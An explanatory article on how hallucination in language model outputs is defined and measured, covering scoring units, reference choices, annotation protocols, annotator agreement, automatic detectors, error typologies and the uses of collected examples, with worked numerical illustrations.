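# Measuring hallucination in language model outputs: collected examples versus systematic scoring

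## What it takes to measure hallucination

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Their output reads fluently even when it is false. A model may give the wrong year for a real event, contradict the article it is summarising, or cite a book that doesn't exist. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant translations that had little to do with the source sentence. It was then applied to summaries that included content not found in the original document, and later to fluent falsehoods in general.

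Hallucination, in its broad current sense, is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the reference. The reference is whatever a checker compares the output with, which may be a supplied text, outside knowledge, or the rest of the output. Measuring how often a model hallucinates requires many decisions beyond this definition, as a single answer can show.

### One answer, several rates

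Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Forth Bridge and gets this (invented) reply:

> The Forth Bridge is a steel railway bridge in Scotland. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. It opened in 1896. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015. Margaret Ainslie tells its full story in *Rivets and Rain*.

Suppose a model's answer about a bridge gives the wrong opening year instead of 1890 and mentions a book that doesn't exist, but is otherwise true. How much of the answer is hallucinated depends on the unit of scoring, which is what a checker marks as hallucinated or not.

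| Unit of scoring | Units in the answer | Hallucinated units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Claim | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Token | 40 | 6 | 15% |

The eight claims are that the bridge is steel, carries a railway, is in Scotland, was designed by Fowler and was also designed by Baker, plus the claims about its opening year, its UNESCO listing and the book. Someone else could reasonably split the text into six or ten claims. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models work with, but for simplicity the table counts each word or number as one token. The six bad tokens are the year, the author's two names and the three words of the title. A stricter annotator would mark the whole last sentence, which would raise the token rate to nearly 28%.

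Which of these figures is relevant depends on how the reply will be used. A student who copies the whole reply into an essay also copies its errors, so the rate by answer is the relevant one. An editor who plans to correct the text needs to know where the errors are, which requires scoring by claim or token.

Whether errors are counted by claim or by response can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on prompts from actual use, shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. So o3 is very slightly ahead by claim and behind by response, though both gaps are small enough that they could be noise.

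If each claim is wrong with probability p and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Longer answers therefore score worse when graded by answer, even when each claim is just as reliable. o3's responses averaged about nine claims, and 12.7% of its claims were wrong, so the formula predicts an error in roughly 70% of responses. The chart's figure is far lower, at 22%, but it covers only major errors, and many of the errors may have been minor. Errors may also have clustered in a few bad responses. The chart does not have enough detail to separate these two explanations.

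OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document on safety tests published with the model, reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. For example, if a hypothetical model makes five claims per answer with a 10% error rate per claim, the formula gives an error in 41% of its answers. If its successor has an 8% error rate per claim but makes six claims per answer, 39% of its answers contain an error. A person reading whole answers would hardly notice the improvement, even though the error rate per claim fell by a fifth.

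### Three choices in every definition

Measuring hallucination requires a unit to count and a definition of when that unit counts as a hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 human evaluations, identifies three choices in the definition: which reference to check claims against, whether a claim must contradict that reference or merely lack support in it, and how finely to divide the errors.

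Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend entirely on what it is checked against. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news text that wrongly calls Taylor Swift's album *1989* "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is a hallucination if checked against facts about the world, but not if checked against the news text. The reverse is true of a summary that silently corrects the title to *1989*. Both standards are defensible, but a tool that summarises contracts should surely be checked against the source text, since a model that "corrects" a contract is dangerous.

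Liu and colleagues propose formally defining what counts as a hallucination before scoring. The evaluator specifies a reference world W, the part of it the model can see, and a policy P for resolving conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". Each claim c in the answer to a prompt x then gets a value T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. No complete W exists for open questions about the world, so they recommend a bounded, dated stand-in, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The score then measures consistency with that snapshot, including its mistakes.

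The second choice is whether to count "unknown" claims as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count them. Qi and colleagues describe the usual meaning of the term more broadly, as text that "contradicts or lacks support from" its source or outside knowledge. Suppose the reference for the Forth Bridge reply is a short encyclopedia article that gives the opening year but doesn't mention books. The article contradicts the year 1896 but not the claim about *Rivets and Rain*. An annotator who requires contradiction finds one hallucinated claim in eight, or 12.5%, and one who also counts missing support finds two. If the article also omits the UNESCO listing, the second annotator has to count that as a third hallucinated claim, even though it is true.

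So the broad rule catches invented books but also counts true statements as hallucinations when a thin reference leaves them out. The narrow rule avoids this error but misses the inventions. A reference that is complete on some matter partly solves the problem, because leaving something out is then evidence that it doesn't exist. In one of the examples from Liu and colleagues, a model that operates a web browser reports clicking a "Submit" button. The page's code contains only "Confirm" and "Cancel" buttons, and the evaluators' rules treat the code as a full list, so the claim is false and not just unsupported. A full library catalogue would similarly show whether Ainslie's book exists.

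The third choice is whether annotators mark each unit only as hallucinated or not, or also sort errors by type or severity. The wrong year is an inconsistent error, a claim that contradicts the reference, and the book is a fabricated error, a claim the reference doesn't support. Finer labels need not change the total, but two models with the same total can fail in quite different ways, which yes-or-no labels hide. OpenAI's "major" errors are classified by severity, so their total depends on where someone set the threshold for "major".

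Because the definition covers only what a model states "as plain fact", scoring also needs a rule for how to count answers like "I don't know", which contain no hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to the remaining 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model's error rate is 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it attempted, or 33% of the questions it did not get right. For o4-mini, the same three rates are 75%, 76% and 99%.

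Readers easily confuse hallucination rates calculated over different sets of responses. The newsletter writer karozieminski had to explain that GPT-5.5's "hallucination rate" of 86% on one benchmark was a share of only the responses that were not correct. The newsletter also reports an accuracy of 57%, so hallucinations made up about 37% of all responses.

### The parts of an annotation protocol

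A hallucination rate is the share of units in a defined population of outputs that are hallucinated. To produce one, researchers need an annotation protocol, a set of written rules that fixes the following:

- the population, meaning all the outputs that the rate describes (say, every English answer a chatbot gave in March)
- the sample, and how the researchers drew it from the population
- the definition, with the three choices above
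- the unit of scoring, and how to split text into units
- the guidelines that annotators follow in doubtful cases, such as whether "probably opened in 1896" is an error
- the annotators: how many there are, what they know about the subject and which languages they read
- the agreement check, in which at least two people label the same outputs without seeing each other's labels
- the settlement of disputes, for example by majority vote, by discussion or by a senior annotator

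The population of prompts is easy to overlook, and it can change while the name of the measure stays the same. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate under 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance, when the model could browse the web. For GPT-5.5, four months later, the company used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August versions of that model, uses three sets of prompts: one heavy in factual questions, one of user-flagged failures, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says the resulting values do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses flagged conversations, and the company expects error rates on them to be "much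 higher than the true error rates in production".

A hard sample is a sensible way to compare two models, since easy prompts produce few errors and therefore little information. But a reader who compares the GPT-5.2 figure with a later one from flagged conversations would conclude that the models got worse, which the figures don't show.

Sample size also matters. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% and back again within two days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI told her that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that the system card has barely any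 detail on OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items.

Knowing how many responses were tested would have helped readers interpret the 4.2% rate. If the test used 500 randomly drawn responses, the 95% margin from sampling alone would be about 1.8 percentage points on either side. With 5,000 responses, it would be about 0.6 points. Noise of a "few percentage points" is large relative to a rate of 4.2%, and without the protocol an outsider cannot judge whether 2% and 4.2% are really different results.

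A paper that only shows examples lacks most of the items on the list. Its evidence is a case collection, a set of hallucinations that someone noticed or went looking for. Its strength is that the reader can usually see what the author took to be wrong, and can often check it. But first, it doesn't define a population or a sample, so ten false answers might come from twelve attempts or twelve thousand. It usually also has no second annotator, so nobody knows whether another careful person would have called the same ten answers hallucinations.

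### Agreement between annotators

Even with a full protocol, people disagree. Suppose two annotators each read the same 100 answers and flag those that contain a hallucination.

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| First annotator does not flag | 7 | 70 | 77 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 answers, so raw agreement is 85%. This sounds better than it is, because most answers are sound and two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. Kappa is a measure that discounts the luck. If the annotators flagged answers at random, but at the same rates as in the table, both would flag an answer with probability 0.23 × 0.22 = 0.05, and both would pass it with probability 0.77 × 0.78 = 0.60. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.65. Kappa is the agreement beyond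 chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By common rules of thumb 0.57 is moderate.

Kappa drops when hallucinations are rare. If the two annotators both flag only 2 answers, differ on the same 8 and 7 as before, and both pass the other 83, raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement rises to about 0.83 and kappa falls to 0.13. As models improve and make fewer errors, low kappas will become more common even if annotators are no more careless than before, so it helps to publish the whole table. A high kappa only means that the annotators were consistent, since two people who both mistakenly believe that the Forth Bridge opened in 1896 would agree perfectly about that date.

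The hallucination rate depends on the rule for settling disputed answers. With the same labels from the first table, a researcher who keeps only the shared flags reports a rate of 15%, while one who also keeps the flags on the 15 disputed answers reports 30%.

### When a program does the flagging

Human annotation is slow, and many published rates come from a detector, an automatic method that marks outputs, or parts of them, as hallucinated. OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors when it produced its GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 figures. This kind of detector is called an LLM judge. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that the judge makes mistakes too.

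To learn how many mistakes, researchers can take a set of outputs that humans have already labelled and run the detector on it. This is a calibration set. Here is an invented one with 1,000 answers, in which the human labels serve as the truth:

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

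Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags (160 of 200, or 80%). Specificity is the share of sound answers that it does not flag (720 of 800, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated (160 of 240, or 67%).

People tend to ask for a detector's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually hallucinated, because it tells them how far to trust a flag. But precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of sound ones (its specificity). If 500 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 400 of them and 50 sound answers, so its precision is about 89%. If only 50 are hallucinated, it flags 40 of them and 95 sound answers, and precision falls to about 30%. Precision measured on a deliberately hard test set will therefore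 usually overstate precision in everyday use, where hallucinations are less common. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the frequency of hallucinations alone, though they can change when the errors are of a different kind or the text is in another language.

Researchers, journalists and companies have three approaches. They can collect examples, the usual approach in public discussion of hallucination. They can have people annotate a sample under a written protocol, which costs the most per answer. Or they can score outputs automatically, which makes very large samples affordable, but the detector's errors carry over into the result.

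## Fabricated and inconsistent errors

The reply about the Forth Bridge contained an inconsistent error (the wrong year) and a fabricated one (the invented book). Researchers make roughly this distinction under several names, and some use the same name for different things.

### The main typologies

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic come from research on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They call a hallucination intrinsic if the model misrepresents material from the article, and extrinsic if it adds material that isn't there. One article was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, whose likely main rival was Labour's Sadiq Khan. Calling Khan a "former London mayor" was an intrinsic hallucination, since Khan and the office both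 appear in the article. Dating the election to 2016 was an extrinsic one, even though the year was correct, because the article doesn't give it.

Most later authors define intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source and extrinsic errors as those that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues originally drew the distinction slightly differently. The source article didn't confirm that Khan had been mayor, but they didn't require it to rule this out before calling the error intrinsic.

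Because chatbots often answer without a source document, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different division in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Factuality hallucinations contradict facts about the world or have no support in them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the rest of the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses nearly the same scheme.

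Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, sorted errors in answers to factual questions into six types and trained a detector, FAVA, to mark them. Their examples are about the footballer Lionel Messi.

| Typology | Type | Example | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | Khan is a "former London mayor" | Usually inconsistent |
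| | Extrinsic | The election is in 2016, a year the article doesn't give | Fabricated relative to the article, though true |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone | Inconsistent with the world |
| | Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" | Fabricated |
| | Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?", the model answers "Paris" | Neither |
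| | Context inconsistency | The Nile rises in mountains, where the supplied text has the Great Lakes region | Inconsistent with the source |
| | Logical inconsistency | 2x = 8, therefore x = 3 | Inconsistent with the answer itself |
| Mishra and colleagues | Entity | Messi was born on 12 June (it was 24 June) | Inconsistent |
| | Relation | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | Inconsistent |
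| | Contradictory | Messi was never captain of Argentina | Inconsistent |
| | Invented | Messi is famous for his "airplane kick" | Fabricated |
| | Unverifiable | Messi likes to sing for his family | Fabricated |
| | Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | Depends on the rules |

Instruction inconsistency doesn't fit well with a definition of hallucination as false or unsupported content. A model that answers "Paris" when the user wanted the question translated has still given a true answer. Liu and colleagues, whose unified definition appeared earlier, treat a model that gets the facts right but ignores the goal as failing to follow instructions, not as hallucinating. A study that counts these errors as hallucinations will report a higher hallucination rate than one that doesn't, even on the same answers.

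### Four meanings of "extrinsic"

Suppose a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference is a short text that names Jane Austen. The model correctly answers "Jane Austen" and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use this as an example of an extrinsic hallucination, and point out that such additions can be accurate. Other authors would disagree about whether it is extrinsic, and why:

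- For Maynez and colleagues, extrinsic content is content missing from the source. The date is extrinsic.
- Huang and colleagues describe extrinsic output as something that neither the source nor outside knowledge bases can verify. A good literary encyclopedia would verify the date, so it isn't extrinsic.
- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, define extrinsic content as content inconsistent with the model's training data. The date is very likely in the training data of any large model, so it isn't extrinsic.
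- ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, use the word for content that doesn't contradict the reference but is superfluous to the task. The user only asked for the author, so the date is extrinsic.

Under the training-data definition, an outdated answer can be wrong without being a hallucination. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, "Tokyo" is wrong, because Paris hosted them that summer. Bang and colleagues don't count this answer as a hallucination, since it agrees with the training data. Huang and colleagues do count outdated answers as hallucinations.

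This definition is also difficult to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by assuming that the data includes Wikipedia and asking about things that don't exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts their tests and describes the Wikipedia assumption as an approximation. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties "extrinsic" to the model's knowledge, but includes cases where the model recalls a fact wrongly, which Huang and colleagues would call a contradiction.

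*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for one harmonised classification scheme. Until there is one, "extrinsic hallucination rates" from two papers are comparable only if both papers define "extrinsic" the same way.

### Why "fabricated" depends on the reference

One reliable source is enough to show that the Forth Bridge didn't open in 1896. To show that nobody wrote *Rivets and Rain*, a checker has to search and find nothing, and the search may be empty only because the checker looked in the wrong place. Mishra and colleagues describe the same difference between their own error types. A checker can usually catch a wrong entity with a single reference, but has to check several sources to catch an invented entity.

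Under their rules, an error is "invented" if the annotator can establish that the thing doesn't exist, and "unverifiable" if it is a factual claim that the retrieved web pages neither support nor contradict. A claim's label can therefore depend on how thoroughly the annotator searched.

The effect on a rate can be large. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, 50 get a detail wrong about something real, and 50 describe things that don't exist. The reference is either complete or covers 80% of the real things the claims are about, and its gaps are equally likely to affect true and false claims.

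| Verdict | Complete reference | Reference with 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 900 | 720 |
| Contradicted | 50 | 40 |
| No support found | 50 | 240 |

The 240 unsupported claims consist of the 50 inventions, plus 180 true claims and 10 claims with wrong details that the thinner reference doesn't cover. An annotator who labels them all "fabricated" reports a rate of 24% instead of 5%, and only about one in five of those labels is right. The measured rate of inconsistent errors drops from 5% to 4%. In general, if the reference covers a share c of real matters, a share i of the claims have wrong details and a share f are invented, the annotator finds contradictions in a share c × i of the claims and no support for a share f + (1 − c)(1 − f). A gap in the reference therefore raises the measured rate of fabrication and lowers that of inconsistent errors. A model may seem to fabricate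 more on some topic, or in some language, only because the reference there is thinner.

Judged by the extrinsic rate alone, journalists' summaries of BBC articles would look worse than those of all four models that Maynez and colleagues tested. Three annotators checked 500 summaries from each model and the 500 that journalists had written. All three marked at least one word as extrinsic in 63% to 72% of the models' summaries, depending on the model, and in 73% of the journalists'. The journalists' summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, which often contained facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat, so the journalists hadn't made things up. By contrast, over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

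An error can also change type when the reference changes. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest. This claim is fabricated relative to the article, which doesn't mention rainforests, but inconsistent relative to any atlas, which would contradict it.

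For these reasons, "no support found", with a list of the sources searched and the date, is a safer label than "fabricated". "Fabricated" is justified only when the reference is complete on the point in question, like the library catalogue in the Forth Bridge example.

### Are fabricated errors harder to detect?

If fabricated errors take more searching, automatic detectors should miss more of them. The evidence for this is mixed. FAVA uses the five most relevant documents from its search. Mishra and colleagues report that it does poorly on invented and unverifiable errors because these often require searching well beyond the top few documents.

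Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse with *HAD*, a family of detectors that covers eleven error types. They report F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and are high only when both are high. The example detector in the previous section, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 73. Without retrieved text, their main detector scored 81 on fabricated entities but only 36 on facts that a model had recalled wrongly, which it often classified as correct. Adding a retrieved Wikipedia passage raised the first score to 98 but the second only to 38.

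In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) help explain the conflict. They ran six current models as judges on test items from both earlier papers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. All six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions when tested on the items from Xu and colleagues, but they showed no consistent gap on the items from Mishra and colleagues.

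ChatGPT and Llama made the errors in the FAVA test set while answering questions, whereas GPT-4o inserted those in the HAD test set on request. Fabrications made on request may be easier to spot, so the result from Xu and colleagues doesn't establish that fabrications are easy to catch in ordinary use.

### Borderline cases

Papers differ on how to treat a true claim that the source lacks. Maynez and colleagues accept additions like "2016" if they are true and improve the summary. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) treats such additions as not necessarily wrong but somewhat undesirable, because the reader can't verify them from the source. Xu and colleagues count unsupported additions as errors only in tasks that require strict adherence to the supplied text.

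A protocol can ask both whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true, instead of choosing one test. Maynez and colleagues did this in two rounds and let the annotators use Wikipedia and Google in the second. For the best of the four models, 26.9% of summaries were free of hallucination, and another 7.8% contained additions that turned out to be true. Someone who only cares about truth would therefore accept 34.7% of the summaries, rather than the 26.9% that the source supports.

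A citation that credits a real author with an invented paper can fit more than one error category. Mishra and colleagues count an error as an entity error if changing one entity makes the sentence true. Replacing the fake title with a real one does that, so the citation could be an entity error and therefore inconsistent. But the title also refers to something that doesn't exist, which makes the error invented. Xu and colleagues divide fabrications into nonexistent entities and made-up information about real entities, such as a false quote. The citation has features of both because the paper doesn't exist but the author does.

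A simple rule is to check whether the cited paper exists. If it exists but someone else wrote it, the error is inconsistent. If it doesn't exist, the error is fabricated, even if the author and journal are real.

Maynez and colleagues don't count something as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document. But they do count "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, although most readers would connect them at once. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter notes that generated texts can contain inferences that are likely but not guaranteed.

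A reader's comment under Reiter's post gives a medical example. If a record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary may call the patient insulin-dependent because this follows from the diagnosis, but it doesn't follow from type 2 diabetes. An annotator without medical knowledge could easily mark the claim the same way in both cases, so the protocol has to specify what background knowledge annotators need and may use.

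**A contradiction within the answer.** Reiter also describes a summary of a medical consultation that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer. At least one of these claims is wrong, but an annotator can't tell which without the original conversation. The annotator can still count an error in the answer as a whole, but a protocol that scores by claim needs a special rule for such pairs.

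Mishra and colleagues count subjective statements as hallucinations, and these made up 9.9% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers. Bang and colleagues don't count controversial statements if the training data contains evidence for them. Excluding subjective statements would cut ChatGPT's error count by about a tenth without any change to its answers.

### Can people and detectors tell the types apart?

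People find it easier to agree that a sentence contains an error than to agree on the type of error. Twenty students labelled the answers in the FAVA set, with two students labelling each answer. Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% agreement on the exact type.

Ul Islam and colleagues ran the most complete test outside English. They had GPT-4 write answers to factual questions and then insert errors of the six FAVA types. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, five annotators per language marked the errors without seeing GPT-4's labels, using a Wikipedia article as the reference. The researchers also machine-translated the FAVA training data into 30 languages, trained a detector on the translations, and scored it token by token against the human labels.

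| Language | F1 for finding hallucinated text | F1 for also naming the type |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 61.6 | 37.2 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 30.1 |
| German | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Russian | 65.5 | 41.5 |
| Turkish | 72.5 | 51.8 |

Some drop is inevitable, since a detector that must also name the type of error can get the type wrong. But a loss of 20 to 29 points is large, and in all five languages the annotators also agreed less on the types of errors than on their location. Ul Islam and colleagues concluded that the detector wasn't good enough at identifying types to estimate a rate for each one, and used only the yes-or-no labels to estimate hallucination rates.

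The task itself may explain part of the difficulty. Annotators had to label something "invented" if it didn't exist and "unverifiable" if the provided reference could neither confirm nor deny it. A single Wikipedia article rarely shows that something doesn't exist, so they had to rely on their own knowledge or on how implausible the claim sounded.

Annotators also seem to have labelled many relation errors as contradictory. Relation errors make up 22% of GPT-4's own labels across the 30 languages, but only 2.5% of the spans that humans labelled in the five languages. Contradictory errors make up 10% of GPT-4's labels and 22% of the humans'. The two sets cover different languages, so this isn't a direct comparison.

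On average, the annotators agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another. But ul Islam and colleagues had kept only annotators who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4 on ten screening samples, which weakens this result as support for GPT-4's labels.

The type counts also don't measure how often models naturally make each kind of error, because GPT-4 was told to insert the errors one type at a time. Among the human-labelled spans, 22% are entity errors and 21% are invented. In the FAVA set, where the models made the errors themselves, 48% are entity errors and 14% are invented.

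The HAD detector did much better. It was right 89% of the time on whether an output contained a hallucination and 83% of the time when it also had to name the type. But half of the test outputs were sound and had no type to name. Xu and colleagues had also removed or rewritten planted errors that didn't clearly match their intended type, and only 66% of the original items passed this check unchanged. This made the test cleaner but removed the borderline cases that annotators disagree about. Even so, the detector often confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output.

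### How many types to keep

The best argument for sorting errors into fine types is that different errors can have different causes and remedies. Huang and colleagues link fabrications to gaps in a model's knowledge, for example about rare diseases or recent events, and departures from a supplied text to the model giving that text too little weight. Bang and colleagues point out that training a model to abstain when it is uncertain prevents hallucinations without adding knowledge, whereas giving it retrieved documents adds knowledge.

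*The Map of Misbelief* describes a case where the cause of an answer matters more than whether it is true. The supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but the model failed to follow its input, and more knowledge about Google wouldn't fix that.

An error's type also affects how an editor can correct it. Entity and relation errors can be repaired by replacing a word or two. Mishra and colleagues recommend removing errors of the other types, since there is often nothing true to put in their place.

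A label based on the text alone is weak evidence of what caused an error. A wrong birth date could come from a false web page in the training data, from a fact that the model saw too rarely to learn, or from an unlucky random choice among likely words. Huang and colleagues say that factual contradictions arise from diverse sources. To find the cause, a researcher has to run an experiment, such as supplying the right document and checking whether the error disappears.

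The main argument for a coarse split is that annotators agree more often. Suppose two annotators mark the same 100 errors and choose the same FAVA type for 60 of them. Of the other 40, 20 are disputes among entity, relation and contradictory, 10 are disputes among invented, unverifiable and subjective, and 10 are disputes between a type in the first group and a type in the second. If the researcher merges the types into inconsistent and fabricated, agreement rises from 60% to 90%. Some of the gain is due to chance, because annotators are more likely to agree by chance with two labels than with six, so the researcher should compare kappas as well. Merging also doesn't resolve disputes over whether an error is inconsistent or fabricated, like the one about the real author and the invented paper.

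The right number of types depends on the purpose:

- To compare the total error rates of two models, yes-or-no labels are enough, provided that both models face the same definition and reference.
- To choose between better retrieval and more abstention, a split into fabricated and inconsistent is a reasonable start, with a separate label for errors against a supplied text.
- To correct answers, an editor needs the exact location of each error and a verdict on whether a true replacement exists. Whether the mistake is an entity or a relation error matters less.
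- To report a rate for each of six types, researchers need errors that models made naturally, acceptable agreement on every type, and a detector whose precision and recall they have measured type by type.

Measuring six separate rates also takes a lot of data. Relation errors were 2.8% of the errors that Mishra and colleagues found in the answers of their largest Llama model. At that frequency, a researcher would need about 3,600 errors to collect 100 relation errors. The Arabic part of the human-labelled set from ul Islam and colleagues has ten relation errors, so if an annotator had labelled one differently, the count would change by a tenth.

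## The case for collecting examples

A single example is enough to show that a rare type of hallucination occurs, though researchers may need thousands of errors to measure how often it does. Advocates of collecting examples also argue that collecting has to come first, because researchers can't count a type of error until someone has noticed it.

### What a single example can prove

Suppose a company claims that its legal chatbot never invents court cases. A tester can refute this claim by finding one invented case and checking it properly. Finding none in 300 random answers wouldn't prove the claim, because a chatbot that invents cases in 1% of its answers would pass that test about 5% of the time.

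Some collected errors are easy to check. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) records an answer in which ChatGPT denied that 103 is prime, claiming that it is divisible by 3 and 101. Dividing 103 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing it by 101 leaves 2, so readers can confirm the error without trusting Borji or a panel of annotators. Other entries are more debatable. Asked how many of five birds remain on a branch after someone shoots one, ChatGPT answered four, which Borji counts as a failure because the riddle's answer is none. Some readers will disagree with that judgment, which they can assess because the archive includes both the question and the answer.

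An example proves only that a particular version of a model can make an error. An older version of ChatGPT couldn't identify what was too small in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small". Borji found that the version of 30 January 2023 could. But a correct answer from the same version wouldn't refute an example, because models' outputs are partly random. When Borji asked ChatGPT how many sons the Prophet Muhammad had, its answers varied between two and four.

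A single error can also do enough harm to matter whatever the overall rate. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of chatbot failures, cites a promotional video in which Google's chatbot Bard got a fact wrong. The mistake contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. In a hallucination rate, it would count as one error, the same as a wrong date that nobody acted on.

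### How examples suggest causes

In one of Borji's examples, a user asks whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. ChatGPT answered that Jupiter is less dense, then correctly gave Jupiter's density as about 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as about 0.69. An annotator who scores each claim would only mark the first one as false. But someone who reads the whole answer can see that the model produced the right figures, so a lack of knowledge probably didn't cause the error. Perhaps the model got the verdict wrong because it wrote "No" before the figures. A researcher could test this by asking for the figures first and the verdict second, on many pairs of planets.

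Borji also asked how many children Mr Smith has if he has four daughters and each daughter has a brother. ChatGPT correctly answered five. When Borji changed the puzzle to a father with four sons who each have a sister, ChatGPT answered eight. Borji took this as a sign that the model had memorised the familiar wording. Two answers are weak evidence for that, because chance could also explain the difference. To test for memorisation, a researcher could reword a hundred well-known puzzles, ask the original and reworded versions many times, and compare their error rates.

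Reading examples can also explain why a total looks wrong. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a project where a language model labelled passages of text and applied several labels more often than the researchers' tests had predicted. One author read 60 random passages for each label that the model had applied, and found that the model repeatedly ignored exclusions in the definitions and labelled passages that only discussed a criterion as if the speaker had used it to judge something. This author also saw the model's explanation for each label, which the authors acknowledge may have biased the author's judgement towards the model's.

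### How researchers build collections

Borji took most of the archive's examples from Twitter, while Le Jeune and colleagues used the AI Incident Database (a public record of AI failures), social media and news sites. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) used reviews of mobile apps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for a user. For *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had language models describe molecules, then read some of the descriptions.

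| Collection | Starting material | How the researchers found the types | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borji | Mainly examples on Twitter | Sorted the examples into categories | 11 |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Over 700 incidents | Reviewed all of them and kept 68 conversations | 10 |
| Massenon and colleagues | 3 million app reviews | Filtered them to about 20,000 and read 1,000 | 7 |
| Mittal and colleagues | 163,487 Reddit posts | Read 120 posts about failures, then searched for more types with a language model | 23 |
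| Yuan and colleagues | Descriptions of molecules by seven models | Read 50 random descriptions | 4 |

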